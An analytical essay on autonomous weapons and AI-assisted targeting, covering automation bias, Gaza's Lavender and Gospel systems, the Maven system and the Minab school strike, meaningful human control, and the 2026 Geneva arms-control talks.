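The Harvard National Security Journal published a symposium on Heller's article in 2025. Schwarz and Renic turned his main charge against him, accusing him of comparing real soldiers with an idealised machine. One of his figures for object recognition, 94.78 per cent accuracy, came from a company's own material. Another, of nearly 95 per cent for detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a product that scans visitors to shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is much evidence of how a machine would perform in a ruined, smoke-filled street where the enemy is trying to deceive its sensors.

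Marta Bo (2025) rejected the comparison between humans and machines. She pointed out that there are no good statistics on human targeting errors, so a machine has no clear standard to beat. She also noted that armed forces mostly combine people and machines, so it is more useful to study how they perform together.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, concedes that company claims deserve suspicion and that his prediction could prove wrong, but he insists that evidence can refute it. He argues that a state should use an autonomous weapon only where it can show that the weapon obeys the law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban fighting. Critics object that no test can cover every battlefield. Heller replies that no training can prepare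 a soldier for every battlefield either, and that instructors cannot safely expose recruits to a real fear of death.

Heller's standard is a fair one for choosing between a soldier and a machine for the same attack, but it does not account for how many attacks there will be. If a machine makes half as many fatal mistakes per attack and its owner launches three times as many attacks, mistaken deaths rise by 50 per cent. In the 2023 article, Heller says the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is a related one, that by reducing casualties they make it easier for democracies to go to war. He adds that most modern weapons have had the same effect.

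Schwarz has since proposed, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), asking whether current practice is likely to lead to a more violent future instead of what would make a weapon legally compliant. That question is closer to the scale premise but much harder to answer with a test.

### Unlawful orders and appeals for mercy

A soldier can refuse an unlawful order. Heller quotes Duncan Purves and two colleagues, who argue that an autonomous weapon without moral judgement "cannot resist an immoral order in the way that a human soldier might". Dawes (2022) argues more broadly, in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, that atrocities come from systems more than from personalities. Writing for Article 36, which works to reduce harm from weapons, he argues that autonomous weapons extend what any user can do, including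 users who care little for the law. People can also reprogram the weapons, and cheap ones will probably spread to armed groups.

Heller answers that engineers could build the basic rules of war into a weapon so that no commander can override them. Such a weapon would never attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, whereas soldiers often obey orders to do so. The record of refusals at Józefów and My Lai supports his claim about soldiers. But the proposal works only if the weapon's owner wants it to. A government intent on massacring civilians could buy weapons without those rules, or keep the rules and define everyone in a village as a combatant, which is roughly what Calley said he had done in his own mind.

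This also weakens one of Heller's statistics. To show how seldom compassion protects civilians, he cites a list of 20 conflict locations where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Most killing on that scale has to be organised, and the people responsible for it are the least likely to install an ethical governor.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the United Nations expert on unlawful executions, granted that robots would not act from "revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear". But he objected that the person they target has no way, "futile or not", of appealing to the humanity of the enemy.

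The words "futile or not" make this an objection about dignity, which would stand even if no soldier had ever listened to such an appeal. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins support it by arguing that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other agents who can understand the value of a life. They leave open whether this objection outweighs the lives that machines might save. They also observe that if a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, it cannot kill for the wrong ones either.

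Pleas for mercy also reduce the number of dead if they sometimes succeed. Heller thinks they seldom can, since a bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot hear anyone plead. Much modern killing is done out of earshot, but soldiers who search houses or guard prisoners can usually hear pleas, and they are also the soldiers best placed to commit a massacre. Nobody has counted how often they let someone go, because a decision not to kill usually leaves no record.

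### A mistake in the Khowst mountains

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a twenty-seven-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Ray Ramos was leading a patrol of US Army Rangers. Twenty hours into the fight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they shot at the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

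He concludes that armies should not remove people from lethal decisions in close combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks telling these apart takes judgement, and that AI only computes. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He also says software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day.

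His own case supports the software better than it supports the conclusion. Nobody in it was cruel, and Ramos does not describe panic. Several reports agreed but were wrong, and he acted on them as a reasonable person would. A machine with the same reports might well have fired too. Arkin could say that a robot could have taken the risk of waiting, whereas Ramos believed the enemy was about to reach his men. The case does show a person immediately taking responsibility for an error, which no weapon can do, though that did not protect the two Rangers.

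Ramos and Heller both expect machines to do best in the air and at sea and worst in close fighting among civilians, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. The disagreement remains over autonomous weapons aimed at people, and the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed its call for a ban on these.

### Passion, error and policy

Arkin and his critics are largely talking about different deaths. Some civilians die because a soldier is enraged or terrified and shoots people he knows, or could easily see, are harmless. Others die because an attacker mistakes them for combatants or misses his target. Others die because of policy, when someone orders their deaths or planners foresee them and go ahead. Not all of these deaths are crimes. An honest and reasonable mistake is usually not a war crime, and planners may lawfully accept proportionate civilian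 deaths, so error accounts for a smaller share of unlawful killing than of innocent deaths.

Suppose that automation prevents 90 per cent of deaths from passion and half of those from error. The table shows the result for two imaginary conflicts, each of which would kill 100 civilians without automation.

| | Mostly errors | Mostly policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from passion, error and policy | 5, 70, 25 | 5, 5, 90 |
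| Deaths with automation, if policy killing stays the same | 60.5 | 93 |
| Deaths with automation, if policy killing rises by half | 73 | 138 |

In the conflict where errors caused most of the deaths, policy killing would have to rise to more than two and a half times its old level before automation increased the death toll. In the other, an 8 per cent increase would be enough. Conflicts also differ enormously in size, so a small increase in a large campaign can outweigh a large reduction in a smaller war. If automation saved 40 per cent of the victims in a war that would have killed 10,000 civilians, it would save 4,000 people, but making a campaign that kills half a million just 1 per cent deadlier would kill 5,000 more.

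The best data concern error. A 2018 study by Larry Lewis attributed about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, and Gregory McNeal's estimate for civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq was 70 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because casualties include the wounded. Both also come from wars in which the attackers generally said they were trying to avoid civilians, so they are not evidence about armies that are not trying. Dawes suspects that official reports undercount civilian harm from drones, which could also distort these percentages.

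Evidence on killings driven by passion includes surveys like the one from Iraq, and court cases, which cover only reported crimes. For killings carried out as policy, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden records deliberate killings of civilians by governments and organised armed groups. Its totals give a sense of how many people die this way, though the Rwandan genocide dominates them. They do not separate massacres that commanders ordered from those that angry soldiers began themselves.

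None of these sources divides civilian deaths among passion, error and policy for even one war. Data on autonomous weapons are even scarcer, because almost no attacks have a public record from which to calculate an error rate. Armies could collect much of what is missing. For every attack that killed a civilian, by a soldier or a machine, investigators would need to record who the attacker thought the victim was, what the orders allowed, and how many similar attacks had killed no civilians. But an army that kills civilians as a matter of policy has no reason to keep such records honestly, so deaths from policy, which make up the largest share in the worst conflicts, would remain the hardest to measure.

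## What automated targeting does to the people who use it

Armies that use targeting decision-support systems have a person approve each attack. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, promised that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. The policemen at Józefów also made the final decision each time they fired, so the argument depends on whether the person who approves a strike still has any reluctance that could stop it.

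### Time, scores, responsibility and trust

Software that proposes targets in seconds may leave a person too little time to notice a reason for holding back. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as these tools become normal, armies risk giving up human consideration to gain speed. But the shortage of time is partly a matter of staffing, and commanders who don't assign enough people are choosing to accept less checking. Checking each of 1,000 proposed targets for half an hour would take 500 hours, which 42 people could do in one twelve-hour shift.

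Software can also show a person as a score or a dot on a map, without a face or a voice. The remoteness experiments suggest that this may make killing feel less bad. But the same file can include other information alongside the score, such as the number of children in the person's house.

Responsibility for a killing becomes harder to assign as more people contribute to it. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders each hold only part of the responsibility, and that states exploit this to avoid blame. He supports this with argument rather than measurement. Bandura's 1975 experiment is better evidence that sharing responsibility changes what people do, because participants who shared it chose stronger shocks.

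Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it deserves. A person may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the machine gave no warning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer has an 82 per cent chance of seeing 200 sound ones in a row, and then has little reason to look hard at the next. Such a system could still cause fewer mistaken deaths than a less accurate one that people watch closely.

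Haste and misplaced trust mostly make a person less likely to know what he is approving, while scores and divided responsibility mostly make it bother him less. Both effects lead to deaths, but only the second is a loss of restraint in the strict sense.

### Güneysu and moral deskilling

In the 2026 article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Gökhan Güneysu of Anadolu University in Turkey argues that autonomous weapons will gradually destroy soldiers' moral judgement. Güneysu applies Kelman's three processes to these weapons. The weapon becomes an authority because it never tires and keeps succeeding, and its operators begin to treat its solutions as orders from a seasoned veteran. Killing becomes routine because machines take over the work that needs judgement and leave people to vet operations and maintain the equipment. The dead are dehumanised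 when they are counted only to show whether the weapon has met its quota.

The comparison with authority is the least certain of these. Calley's men obeyed officers who could punish them and take the blame. A computer can do neither, and Doliński and Grzyb found that people obey even a human authority less when he leaves the room. A commander who tells his staff to trust the computer is closer to the kind of authority Calley's men obeyed.

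Güneysu's main concept is moral deskilling, the loss of ethical judgement through lack of practice. In 1974 Harry Braverman used "deskilling" to describe how factory workers lost crafts that automation had made unnecessary. The philosopher Shannon Vallor later extended the idea to soldiers. She follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire virtues by exercising them. If soldiers seldom had to judge whether an attack is right, experienced ones would lose the skill and new recruits would never acquire it. Güneysu is therefore more concerned with a slow decline of the whole profession than with any single violation of the law.

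Other scholars are unconvinced by Vallor's prediction that soldiers will be deskilled. Nigel Biggar expects them to become "differently skilled", and Guha and Galliott call the prediction speculative. Güneysu replies that researchers have documented deskilling in other occupations, such as nursing, and that it is natural to expect it in armies too.

There is some good evidence of deskilling in medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that experienced doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI and in 22 per cent afterwards. But spotting a growth is a perceptual skill, and it isn't clear that reluctance to kill needs practice in the same way. The men of Police Battalion 101 found killing easier the more of it they did.

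Güneysu offers two military cases, but neither shows autonomous weapons deskilling anyone. The first is American signature strikes, in which drone crews attacked men whose behaviour matched a pattern, without knowing who they were. People piloted those drones and chose when to fire. The second is Gaza, where he cites Israeli soldiers who mocked the dead and the filmed demolition of a building as a birthday present for a soldier's two-year-old daughter. Soldiers can do such things without targeting software. Güneysu also mentions other possible causes, including Israel's military superiority, the army's culture and its rules for opening fire, and writes that further research must establish how much of the dehumanisation comes from AI.

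The article is mostly prediction, though Güneysu often writes as if the outcome were certain. Testing the prediction would require following officers over several years to see whether those who worked with the software became less likely to object to a doubtful strike than those who did not.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured trust in a machine directly. In May 2025, they gave 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or enemy. An adviser, described as either an AI system or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education,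 who had done the same task in 2022.

| Response to AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the last row are higher because they cover only trials in which the advice was wrong. They are also adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill at the task. The 95 per cent intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, do not overlap. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they heard that their adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when they heard that it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

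It is less certain that military education made the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right against 52 per cent. The researchers adjusted for this but could not adjust for everything. Chatbots became popular between the two surveys, and the cadets were all at one American academy. They were also students working at a screen, without enemy fire or a commander waiting for an answer.

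The cadets also did no better at accepting correct advice, which can matter just as much. Kahn and colleagues point out that the Vincennes's combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

The experiment could not measure moral restraint, because the task had no victims and participants only had to name the aircraft. A person's trust in a machine is well calibrated if his confidence in it matches its accuracy. Restraint depends on what he is prepared to do at a given level of confidence, and the firing threshold L/(V + L) helps to separate restraint from trust. Suppose an officer's threshold is 90 per cent, because he gives a mistaken killing nine times the weight of a correct one, and the software reports 95 per cent when the true figure is 80. He would approve the strike if automation bias led him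 to believe the 95, but would refuse if his trust were well calibrated and he estimated 80.

Now suppose he cares less about civilians and gives a mistaken killing only three times the weight. His threshold falls to 75 per cent, so he approves the strike even though he knows exactly how unreliable the software is. Training in the limits of AI would not change his mind. Or he may care as much as before, but his commander has ordered everyone to attack at 75 per cent, so he follows the commander's judgement instead of his own.

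An automated targeting system weakens restraint if using it makes people more willing to accept deaths. If commanders had already decided to accept more deaths, the system carries out their decision but did not cause their callousness. Investigators cannot tell which of these happened from the number of dead, but they sometimes can from the dates of orders and the testimony of the people involved.

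### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel used several targeting systems in Gaza after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023. Gospel proposes buildings to bomb. Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Conversation reported that a third system, called Where's Daddy?, alerts the army when a suspect returns home, often to his family.

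The best-known account of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* in April 2024. They described a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found 90 per cent of them correct, and about two weeks into the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. One officer said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man. He checked dozens a day and felt that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

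The officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant it bombed, and on some occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine every target independently and that officers assess each strike for proportionality.

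If the officers were right, the limit on civilian deaths mattered far more than the error rate. In 100 strikes on marked men, a 10 per cent error rate means that ten of the targets were not militants. The limit allowed up to 1,500 or 2,000 other people to die in the same strikes. Most strikes presumably killed far fewer than the limit, but even if they killed an average of one bystander each, bystanders would outnumber misidentified men by ten to one. A classifier that made no errors would have spared only the ten men and whoever was near them.

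Even the short reviews may not have been due to a heavy workload, since reviewing 50 targets at 20 seconds each takes less than 17 minutes. The officer no doubt had other duties, but according to Abraham, the army did not require him to examine the intelligence behind the machine's choices, so he had no official reason to take longer.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think that the early account of officers having only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. Abraham's sources gave a different account of how carefully people checked, but they also described a threshold that people set. One said the number of people marked depended on where the army set it, and that when the army used a broader definition of a militant, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence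 workers.

The timing also suggests that the decision to accept more deaths came before officers relied on Lavender. The New York Times reported, also in December 2024, that an order issued on 7 October allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit had rarely reached ten. The military acknowledged its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law. Lavender received sweeping approval about two weeks after the order, so the higher limit cannot have come from officers growing used to its lists.

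Güneysu's account of Gaza fits the idea that commanders used AI to do what they already wanted better than it fits moral deskilling. He writes that senior officers wanted to create havoc in Palestinian society and that Gospel then carried their plan to extremes. He also cites Chris Gray's claim that the AI programs served as a cover for wanton destruction. If Gray is right, commanders did not need a machine to weaken their restraint.

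One officer's testimony suggests that the machine made killing easier for him. The Guardian, with which +972 shared its interviews (Fortune, 2024), quoted him as saying that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. He had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier grieving for a friend. Arkin could use the same remark, since he wants to keep that soldier's grief out of the decision. The officer's single recollection does not show whether he would have refused any strike without Lavender.

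The people who planned these strikes must have had some awareness of the families, even when they worked from scores. Officers had to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, and the army used Where's Daddy? to learn when men were at home. The planners knew of the expected deaths at least as a number, and they had orders on how many were acceptable.

The software did remove a different limit, the labour of finding targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and produced 100 in a day once it had Gospel. An army that accepts 20 deaths per strike kills few people if it has few places to bomb. Most of the evidence from Gaza therefore suggests that the army used automated targeting to carry out a decision to accept more deaths, and that the automation greatly enlarged the decision's effect. There is much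 less evidence that it also weakened the restraint of the people who used it.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States began its war against Iran on 28 February 2026 with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It proposes targets, ranks them, and suggests which unit should attack and with what. After a strike, it can use damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes.

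CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, ten times what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the White House. These numbers include radars, factories and command posts, so they don't measure how many people died.

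Maven also reduces the number of people who might object. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using it matched, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If one person in a hundred would notice and report something wrong with a strike, a staff of 2,000 would include about 20 such people, while a staff of 20 would have an 82 per cent chance of including none. The comparison leaves out the many analysts who collect the intelligence, but they may never learn which strikes their work led to.

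A supplier can also refuse, but like a soldier, it may be replaced. Maven had included Claude, Anthropic's language model, since late 2024. Klare writes that the Pentagon barred Anthropic after it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and then recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take its place.

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and other counts exceed 170. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

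Critics blamed AI in the days after the strike, but reports later in March blamed people. The building had once belonged to a military base. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who thought it was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, along with public information about the school. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised, one analyst did notice the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people who planned the strike because the military's systems were not connected. Albergotti concluded that AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

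In October Bloomberg reported the case with a different emphasis, citing people involved in the military's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, they said that the records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

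Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they are compatible. People left a false label in a database, and the software passed it to other people who believed it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures in this way even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the 2015 attack on the Afghan hospital and a 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon made similar deadly mistakes before it used AI to choose targets on a large scale.

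The staff had reasons not to trust Maven too much. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are old and cover only object recognition in images. At Minab the weak point was an out-of-date record, which a system that recognised every object correctly might also have accepted.

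Minab differs from the bombing of homes in Gaza because nobody is known to have realised there were children in the building and attacked anyway. Albergotti's sources said the military would have removed the site from the list if it had identified the school. If so, the staff did not know the fact that would have made them hold back, and the case is evidence of automation bias rather than a loss of moral inhibition.

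How hard a person looks for a school depends on how much he would mind hitting one. Suppose one in 500 old records conceals a school with 150 people in it. Checking all 500 for half an hour each takes 250 hours and saves 150 lives, or one life for every 100 minutes of work. A staff that gave those lives much weight would think the checks were worth the time. The specialists whose job was to make such checks were missing because of decisions people made about their team. Those decisions are better evidence of weakened concern for civilians than anything Maven did.

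Much of this could change when the Pentagon publishes its inquiry. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had not yet ordered a standard review of the intelligence, and the inquiry's findings were still unpublished in late October. The most useful figure would be how many of Maven's first thousand or so recommendations reviewers rejected. If they rejected far fewer than earlier staffs did from lists of similar quality, the software probably made them less careful. To find out whether it also made them care less about civilians, investigators would have to examine the strikes in which reviewers knew civilians were present.

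## What could take the place of human restraint

The substitute premise is that nothing else reliably takes the place of human restraint. It is false if some safeguard prevents more killing than soldiers' refusals did at Józefów and My Lai, where they saved very few people. Several safeguards could probably meet that standard in an army that is trying to spare civilians. It is much harder to find one that would stop a government that wants a massacre, because most safeguards work only if whoever owns the weapons cooperates.

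### Limits built into the weapon

Engineers can limit where an autonomous weapon operates, how long it stays active, what it may attack and how many attacks it may make. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends such limits and supervision by someone who can switch the weapon off. Armies already use some of these limits. According to the ICRC, many autonomous weapons cannot move, and armies sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out of the area a weapon covers.

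A cap on attacks is the simplest limit, because the weapon only has to count. With a cap of five attacks, the weapon that would have attacked 28 people, 10 of them civilians, can kill no more than five. On average, about three of the dead would be combatants and two would be civilians, so the cap does not make the weapon any better at telling them apart. But it limits the number of deaths however bad the classifier is. In the area with 2,000 civilians, where the weapon would otherwise have killed 118 people, it would still kill only five, about four of them civilians.

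The cap also creates a pause in which somebody can look at the results. In the first example, there is a 91 per cent chance that the first five dead include at least one civilian. A person who examines the bodies before allowing five more attacks will therefore probably discover the mistake about the farmers' tools early. Without that inspection, an army can get around the cap by launching six weapons to make 30 attacks.

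For very large killings, a cap on the number of attacks per weapon matters only if a person has to launch each weapon. With a cap of five and one death per attack, killing 100,000 people would take 20,000 weapons. The organiser would again depend on thousands of separate acts by people who might refuse, unless a single command could launch all the weapons.

A time limit is useful partly because it also limits the area a drone can reach. In half an hour, a drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour can reach any point within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. In five minutes it can reach only about 79 square kilometres. So if an enemy sends the drone false navigation signals and it crosses its boundary, a short time limit still restricts how far it can go. The commander's knowledge of who is in the area is also less likely to go out of date in five minutes than in half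 an hour.

Limits on the type of target can prevent whole kinds of mistakes. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians again by the afternoon. This rule would have excluded as a target the propane tank that the drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for.

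A rule to halt when civilians are present is more fragile because, like Arkin's ethical governor, it depends on recognising them. If a classifier mistakes a civilian for a combatant 5 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will mistake all three farmers in a group only once in 8,000 such encounters. Otherwise it will detect at least one civilian and the weapon will hold its fire. But if the errors all come from mistaking the same kind of farm tool for a weapon, and all three farmers carry one, it could mistake them all once in 20 encounters. The rule also gives enemy fighters a reason to stay close to civilians, which in turn gives a commander whose weapons keep halting a reason to turn the rule off.

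The ICRC (2026) also wants autonomous weapons to destroy or disable themselves where necessary. In 1996, states accepted a similar rule for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than one mine in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. An army that scattered 10,000 mines could lawfully leave ten working after four months, which is far better than leaving thousands for decades.

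Built-in limits can prevent many errors, though hacking and faulty software can defeat them. They offer little protection against an owner who leaves them out. Even armies that use them now may relax them, because military investment is moving, according to the ICRC, towards swarms, a broader range of targets and attack drones that search for targets while they fly.

### Meaningful human control

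Meaningful human control requires that a person understand a particular use of force, decide on it and be able to stop it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, stress that having somebody formally "in the loop" is not enough, and add that this person must be answerable for what happens. For a person to have this control, an army has to provide information about the target, time to consider it and authority to say no. Stopping an attack after launch also requires a working communications link.

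In Ukraine, both armies constantly jam each other's drones. Designers can program a drone to abandon its attack if it loses contact with its operator, but then the enemy can defeat it by jamming. If jamming cuts off 70 per cent of the drones, an army that follows this rule needs more than three times as many to carry out the same number of attacks. This gives armies a strong incentive to let drones find their own targets instead.

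There are other ways to deal with jamming. Both armies have used drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag. A person can also choose the target while the radio link works and let software follow it for the rest of the flight. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link one kilometre from the target, it cannot be recalled for the last 36 seconds. A child could walk up to the target in that time, but a person has still decided whom or what to attack.

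If neither option is available, the person has to exercise control before launch by choosing a small area, a short time and a kind of target he has good reason to expect there. How much control this gives him depends on the built-in limits and how well he knows the area. Jamming makes human control harder and more expensive, but it does not force an army to send out drones with orders to attack whatever they find.

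Fast approvals are a different problem, because the person has a link but does not really decide. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man, as one of Yuval Abraham's sources described, has decided very little. Sometimes the speed is unavoidable. A ship's crew that detects a missile five kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second, has about 17 seconds before it hits. Crews therefore switch their defensive guns to automatic in advance and keep the ability to cancel. This is acceptable because the target is a missile, and it would be much harder to justify for a list of people asleep at home.

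An army could test whether reviewers check the targets they approve by planting false ones. Airport security services already test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of harmless bags. If reviewers rejected 45 of 50 civilians planted among the targets, they would evidently be checking. If they rejected five, the army would have very little human control over its targeting, even with a person reviewing each target.

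*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every AI agent to an identified legal person, so that somebody is answerable for what it does. Its definition of AI agents includes autonomous weapons. It also calls for a way to revoke an agent's authority while the agent is running. The register might help investigators after an unlawful strike, but it would not restrain a government that kept its weapons off it.

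Even perfect human control only gives a person the opportunity to show restraint. The policemen at Józefów understood what they were doing and could have stopped, but most went on shooting. Control does keep the number of human decisions high, which can help limit a large killing if enough people refuse and the organisers cannot replace them.

### The Red Cross proposal and the American directive

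Law could require the limits that owners would otherwise leave out. The ICRC (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target human beings directly, and would restrict the rest by target, place, duration and scale.

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because they endanger civilians and soldiers who surrender. It also expects that police forces would want such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and it fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. In August 2026 it complained that the diplomats' draft contained no such ban, and that they had removed an earlier rule limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

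The ban on targeting people is the most important part of the proposal for an argument about scale. The rules of distinction and proportionality do not limit how many combatants an army may kill, but this ban would protect both combatants and civilians from autonomous weapons aimed at them. Weapons that attack only tanks and radars still kill the people inside, but they are poorly suited to killing a population.

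The ban would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that targets tanks and a drone that targets people may differ only in their software, which the owner can change in minutes. A treaty would still have some effect on governments that care about their reputation and on companies that want to sell abroad.

The United States has relied on its own policy instead. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the word "appropriate" gives the department wide discretion. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there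 is an urgent military need. It also requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to stop or prompt an operator for input.

The original directive also addressed jamming. If an uncrewed system meant to attack only targets chosen by an operator lost its link to that operator, it was not to start choosing its own. This rule is sensible, and it shows that a military power can set meaningful limits without a treaty. But the department can change the rule without a vote in Congress or the consent of any other country.

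### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The attempt to agree on binding international rules reached a decision point at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the expert group on autonomous weapons works. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objector can block the rest. According to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

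The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. It did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and it left open whether the instrument will be binding. By Løvold's account, the draft at about two in the morning on the last night still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed within an hour and a half.

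The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. It has argued for years, including in a 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies, that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. On this view, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, and it cited an earlier paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It has also held that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

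The American argument is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but the ICRC's proposal would still allow accurate ones that attack missiles or tanks. The argument is weaker for weapons that target people, because nobody has published convincing figures on their accuracy. Russia is right that existing law applies, and the ICRC agrees, but they disagree about whether that law is specific enough to stop a commander who claims his weapon complies. If each state defines human control for itself, a state could define it as pressing the launch button.

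The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called its outcome a "significant step forward", as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both judgements are understandable, since the experts now have a text to write but any member can still prevent it from becoming law.

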